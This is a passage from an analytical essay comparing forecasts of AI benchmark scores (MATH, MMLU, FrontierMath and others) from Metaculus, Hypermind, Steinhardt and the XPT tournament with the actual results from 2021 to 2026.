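Forecasters could have left room for such a jump with little loss to their scores. Take a forecaster with a narrow peak near 12.7% who puts only 0.01% of the probability on the percentage point where the result falls, around 50%. Suppose they instead keep 80% of their probability in the peak and spread the other 20% evenly between 7% and 100%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, they lose at most 0.22 if the peak was right and gain about 3.1 if the answer is 50.3%. The change raises their expected score if they think such a jump has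 more than about a 7% chance. However, Lifland could not enter a distribution of this shape on Hypermind.

All of this is much easier to argue after the event. Evans admitted that he had made no such prediction. He picked LAMBADA after he knew that MATH scores had jumped, and one example cannot show how often this happens with new benchmarks. A forecaster would need a list of all the benchmarks that started with low scores, including those where researchers tried to raise the scores, failed and gave up. Lifland had not seen a thorough analysis of this kind. A 2021 paper on the Dynabench project charted progress on several benchmarks, and many showed large early gains, but charts like this tend to feature the tests that models went on to master.

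At least one similar jump has happened since. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, was 2% until OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%. That is a rise of 2.74 in log-odds, slightly more than Minerva's. In 2021, however, a forecaster could just as easily have compared MATH with COCO, an object-recognition test on which the record was rising by only a few points a year. COCO was a poor guide to a new benchmark because it was old and many teams had worked on it, but nobody had yet shown how much this mattered.

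## Were forecasts made after Minerva any better?

Forecasts made after Minerva were much better for the first year. Three forecasts from July 2022, soon after Google announced Minerva, gave medians for the best MATH score by 30 June 2023. All three were within six points of the actual score, compared with a miss of 37.6 points the year before.

| Forecaster | Median in July 2022 | Result | Error in points |
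|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community | 74% | 69.6% | +4.4 |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 69.6% | +3.4 |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 69.6% | −5.5 |

Two of the three forecasts made after Minerva were too high, but all three were more accurate than the simplest methods of prediction. A forecast that the record would stay at Minerva's 50.3% would have been 19.3 points too low, and one that extended the rise since March 2021 in a straight line would have been roughly 15 points too high.

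### How Steinhardt made his forecast

Steinhardt published his reasoning along with his forecast, so we can check whether he was right for the right reasons. He and his research group spent an hour listing ways to improve on Minerva and guessing how much each would add to the score. A year later, he estimated how much each had contributed.

| Possible improvement | Expected gain in points, July 2022 | Steinhardt's estimate of the actual gain, 2023 |
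|---|---|---|
| A better way to choose among solutions than majority voting | 8, perhaps up to 25 | About 10, but the rules excluded it |
| More training on mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
| Better chain-of-thought methods | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training text | 4, if anyone paid for it | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2 | 5 |
| More general training text | Not on the list | 2 |

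The upper limit of 25 points for the first item came from the Minerva paper. The 62-billion-parameter model produced a correct, soundly reasoned solution in 256 attempts on at least 68% of the problems, but voting gave the right answer on only 43.4%. A perfect method of choosing among the attempts would have raised the score by the difference, about 25 points.

Steinhardt did not expect every improvement to happen. He thought that if a large organisation tried to beat Minerva, the median gain would be 21 points, which would take the record to about 71%.

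He then looked at the trend and calculated that the record had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021 (the dates give a figure nearer 2.7). At that rate, it would reach 85.1% in another year. But progress on other language benchmarks had usually slowed after a huge early gain, so he guessed that MATH scores would rise 60% as fast as before, which again gave 71%. He had no formula for the 60%, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker confirmation than it looks.

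He also allowed for a year in which nobody published anything relevant. He counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set records across many tests, about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^−1.7, or 18%. For papers aimed specifically at mathematics he assumed a rate of 1.1 a year, which makes the chance of none 33%. The chance of a year with neither would be 6% if the two were independent. But a year with few new models would probably also have few mathematics papers, and the makers of a new model might not test it on MATH, so he settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress.

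Steinhardt combined all this intuitively into a median of 71%. He raised it to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%, and gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%. The result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution. His original 71% would have been closer, but a single question is too little evidence to conclude that forecasters shouldn't learn from a crowd.

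### Was the reasoning right?

The 69.6% came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper in which OpenAI researchers gave a version of GPT-4 extra training on mathematics. Steinhardt rated his reasoning as good but not great. He had named most of the sources of improvement, but he had forgotten that the next model would train on more text as well as being bigger, and that it could be worse than Minerva in some respects. The OpenAI team used only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics for the extra training, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

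The estimates in the right-hand column of the table are guesses. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or described its training data in any detail, so nobody outside the company could separate their effects. Steinhardt based the 8 points for chain-of-thought methods on an analogy with another model. The OpenAI team had trained GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, only so that it would write one step per line. Steinhardt suspected that this also improved its accuracy, because a similar technique had raised the other model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 74% to 82%. His estimates add up to 18 points, and the actual rise was 19.3. He deserves credit for a good list of causes, but it is much harder to tell whether he estimated the size of each one correctly.

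### Ranking the forecasters

In his 2023 review, Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus community first, slightly ahead of himself. The AI experts in the XPT came next, then the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind came last.

On MATH alone, Steinhardt thought Hypermind had done better than Metaculus or himself, because its distribution was narrower and still included the result. The overall ranking depended on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, on which GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt's median had been 82%, close to that of Metaculus, and the result fell at his 66th percentile. Hypermind's median in July 2022 was 72.5%, and the result was far outside its distribution.

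Steinhardt had argued at the time that Hypermind's figure was too low. The record on MMLU was 67.5%, held by Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. Chinchilla scored 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the test's 57 subjects, while Minerva scored 75.0% on them. A model that combined the strengths of both would score 74.2% overall, 6.7 points above the record, without any new invention. Hypermind's contest stayed open until 14 August, a month after Steinhardt published this argument, so its forecasters had time to use it.

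His own MMLU forecast included a more doubtful step. He estimated from past progress that the record would rise by 10.8 points in a year, but he added those points to 74.2%, a score no model had achieved. Adding them to the actual record would have given 78.3% instead of 85%, which would have put his forecast further from the result.

Two benchmarks are very few for ranking five groups, and the middle rankings rest on indirect evidence. The XPT had not asked about 2023, so in August of that year Steinhardt had no results to judge its forecasts by. He compared them with the latest Metaculus forecast for 2024 instead. Metaculus users saw a 25% chance that the best MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. If the XPT forecasts were sound, both probabilities should have been near 5%. This was a sensible stopgap, but it used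 the forecast of one ranked group to assess two others.

### Scores that did not count

*Let's Verify Step by Step* also reported a score about 10 points higher than 69.6%. The OpenAI team had trained a second model to check solutions and used it instead of majority voting to choose the best one. Steinhardt had expected more from this improvement than from any other. But the higher score did not count, because the team had used training data that the rules did not allow.

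If it had counted, the record would have been close to 80%. All three medians would then have been too low, Hypermind's by about 15 points, and Hypermind's narrow distribution would probably have missed the result on MATH as well as on MMLU. The finding that forecasters slightly overestimated progress on MATH in 2023 therefore depends on a rule about training data.

A second dispute was over whether scores achieved with tools should count. In August 2023, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with Code Interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. This result came too late for the June 2023 question, but it mattered for the later ones. One of MATH's creators argued that such scores should not count. The answer to an AIME problem is one of only 1,000 whole numbers, so a short program can often try them all. The contests ban calculators, and so did the MATH paper's test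 of people.

Other readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed. The text of Metaculus question 11675 did not rule out code, and one reader pointed out that a language model could in principle contain its own internal calculator. The dataset's creator replied that human brains also compute, yet exams distinguish mental arithmetic from using a calculator. That is a good reason to keep the two kinds of score separate, but a weaker reason to apply an unwritten ban to a question that people have already answered. Matthew Barnett's question 8840 avoided the problem because a clarification in early 2022 had excluded calculators.

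### The Metaculus questions to the end

Barnett's question resolved at 94.8%, and the final community median was 95%, with half of the probability between 92.9% and 97.1%. That forecast was easier than its accuracy suggests, because the question stayed open until 1 January 2025, the date used to determine the answer. OpenAI had announced its o1 model in September 2024 with a score of about 95%, so for the last three months forecasters only had to judge whether anyone would beat a published score.

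The same thing happened with MMLU. On the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the closing median for June 2023 was 86.6% and the answer was 86.4%, but OpenAI had already published GPT-4's score in March. A fair test of foresight has to use forecasts made well before the answer was known, such as the July 2022 medians.

Later information does not always improve a forecast, either. On Metaculus question 11675, the median forecast for MATH in June 2023 rose from 74% in July 2022 to 76.3% when the question closed. The result was 69.6%, below even the closing forecast's 25th percentile of 70.7%. Some forecasters may have expected the excluded score from *Let's Verify Step by Step* to count.

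The forecasts for 2024 and 2025 can't be checked against official results, but other evidence gives a good idea of how accurate they were.

| Date | Metaculus median in July 2022 | Last recorded median | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 74% | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 83% | 91.1% | None by October 2025 |
| June 2025 | 88% | 96.8% | None by October 2025 |

The July 2022 median forecast for 2025 was clearly too low. The record had reached 94.8% by January 2025, and LLM Stats' *MATH Leaderboard* lists 97.9% for o3-mini, which OpenAI released that month. Near the top of the scale, the share of unsolved problems shows the error better than the difference in scores. The forecasters had expected the best model to fail on 12% of the problems, and o3-mini failed on about 2%.

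For 2024, the last recorded median of 91.1% suggests that the original forecast of 83% was also too low, by about eight points. The 91.1% is only an estimate by forecasters, but GPT-4 with Code Interpreter had passed 83% in 2023, so the original forecast was almost certainly too low if tools count. After Minerva, Metaculus users predicted the next year well and underestimated the two years that followed.

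### Superforecasters and experts in the XPT

The XPT allows a comparison between generalists and specialists. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that 80 of the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and 89 were experts, and that all of them stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. Few of the experts specialised in AI. Only five AI experts answered one of the tournament's two main questions about when advanced AI would arrive, and only nine answered the other.

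In the first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had already reached 50.3%, so a forecaster who knew this would have been giving only a 5% chance to a gain of another five points in two years. Many of them had probably not heard of Minerva. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had seen the news in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later rounds, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind miss as a warning against underestimating progress again. By the final round, around October, the experts' median for 2024 was 80%.

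The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached in 2024 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
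| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An outcome given a probability of 21.4% is unremarkable on its own, and one given 9.3% is only somewhat surprising. Giving low probabilities to all four outcomes does count against the superforecasters, but the outcomes are related, so this does not amount to four separate failures.

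Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. The experts' higher forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Climate experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may expect more from their own field than outsiders do, which would make them look insightful when the field moves quickly. The tournament also had so few AI experts that their better results on MATH are weak evidence of deeper insight.

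Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

### After MATH

Once models were solving nearly every problem in MATH, forecasters turned to harder tests. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people had predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025.

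| Benchmark | Record when forecasters answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | About 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

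Two medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. None was as far off as Hypermind's forecast for MATH in 2022. On SWE-Bench, some forecasters argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve. That argument would have helped in 2021, but this time it led them to overestimate the score.

AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. This group already believed in rapid progress, and its benchmark forecasts were about right, which suggests that a more typical group's forecasts would have been too low. The participants still badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

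Some forecasters overestimated progress by a wide margin. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast in February 2025 was 65.7%, 25 points above the result, though only 15 people had answered. Progress was also slower than in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI development. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75% as more data came in.

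By the autumn of 2026, underestimates were again the more common error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, though not by much. What they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

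Todd included his own mistakes. In March 2025, he estimated that existing trends implied a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, 62 points above his estimate. The Metaculus median of 65.7% was far too high for December 2025 but would have been 28 points too low for September 2026.
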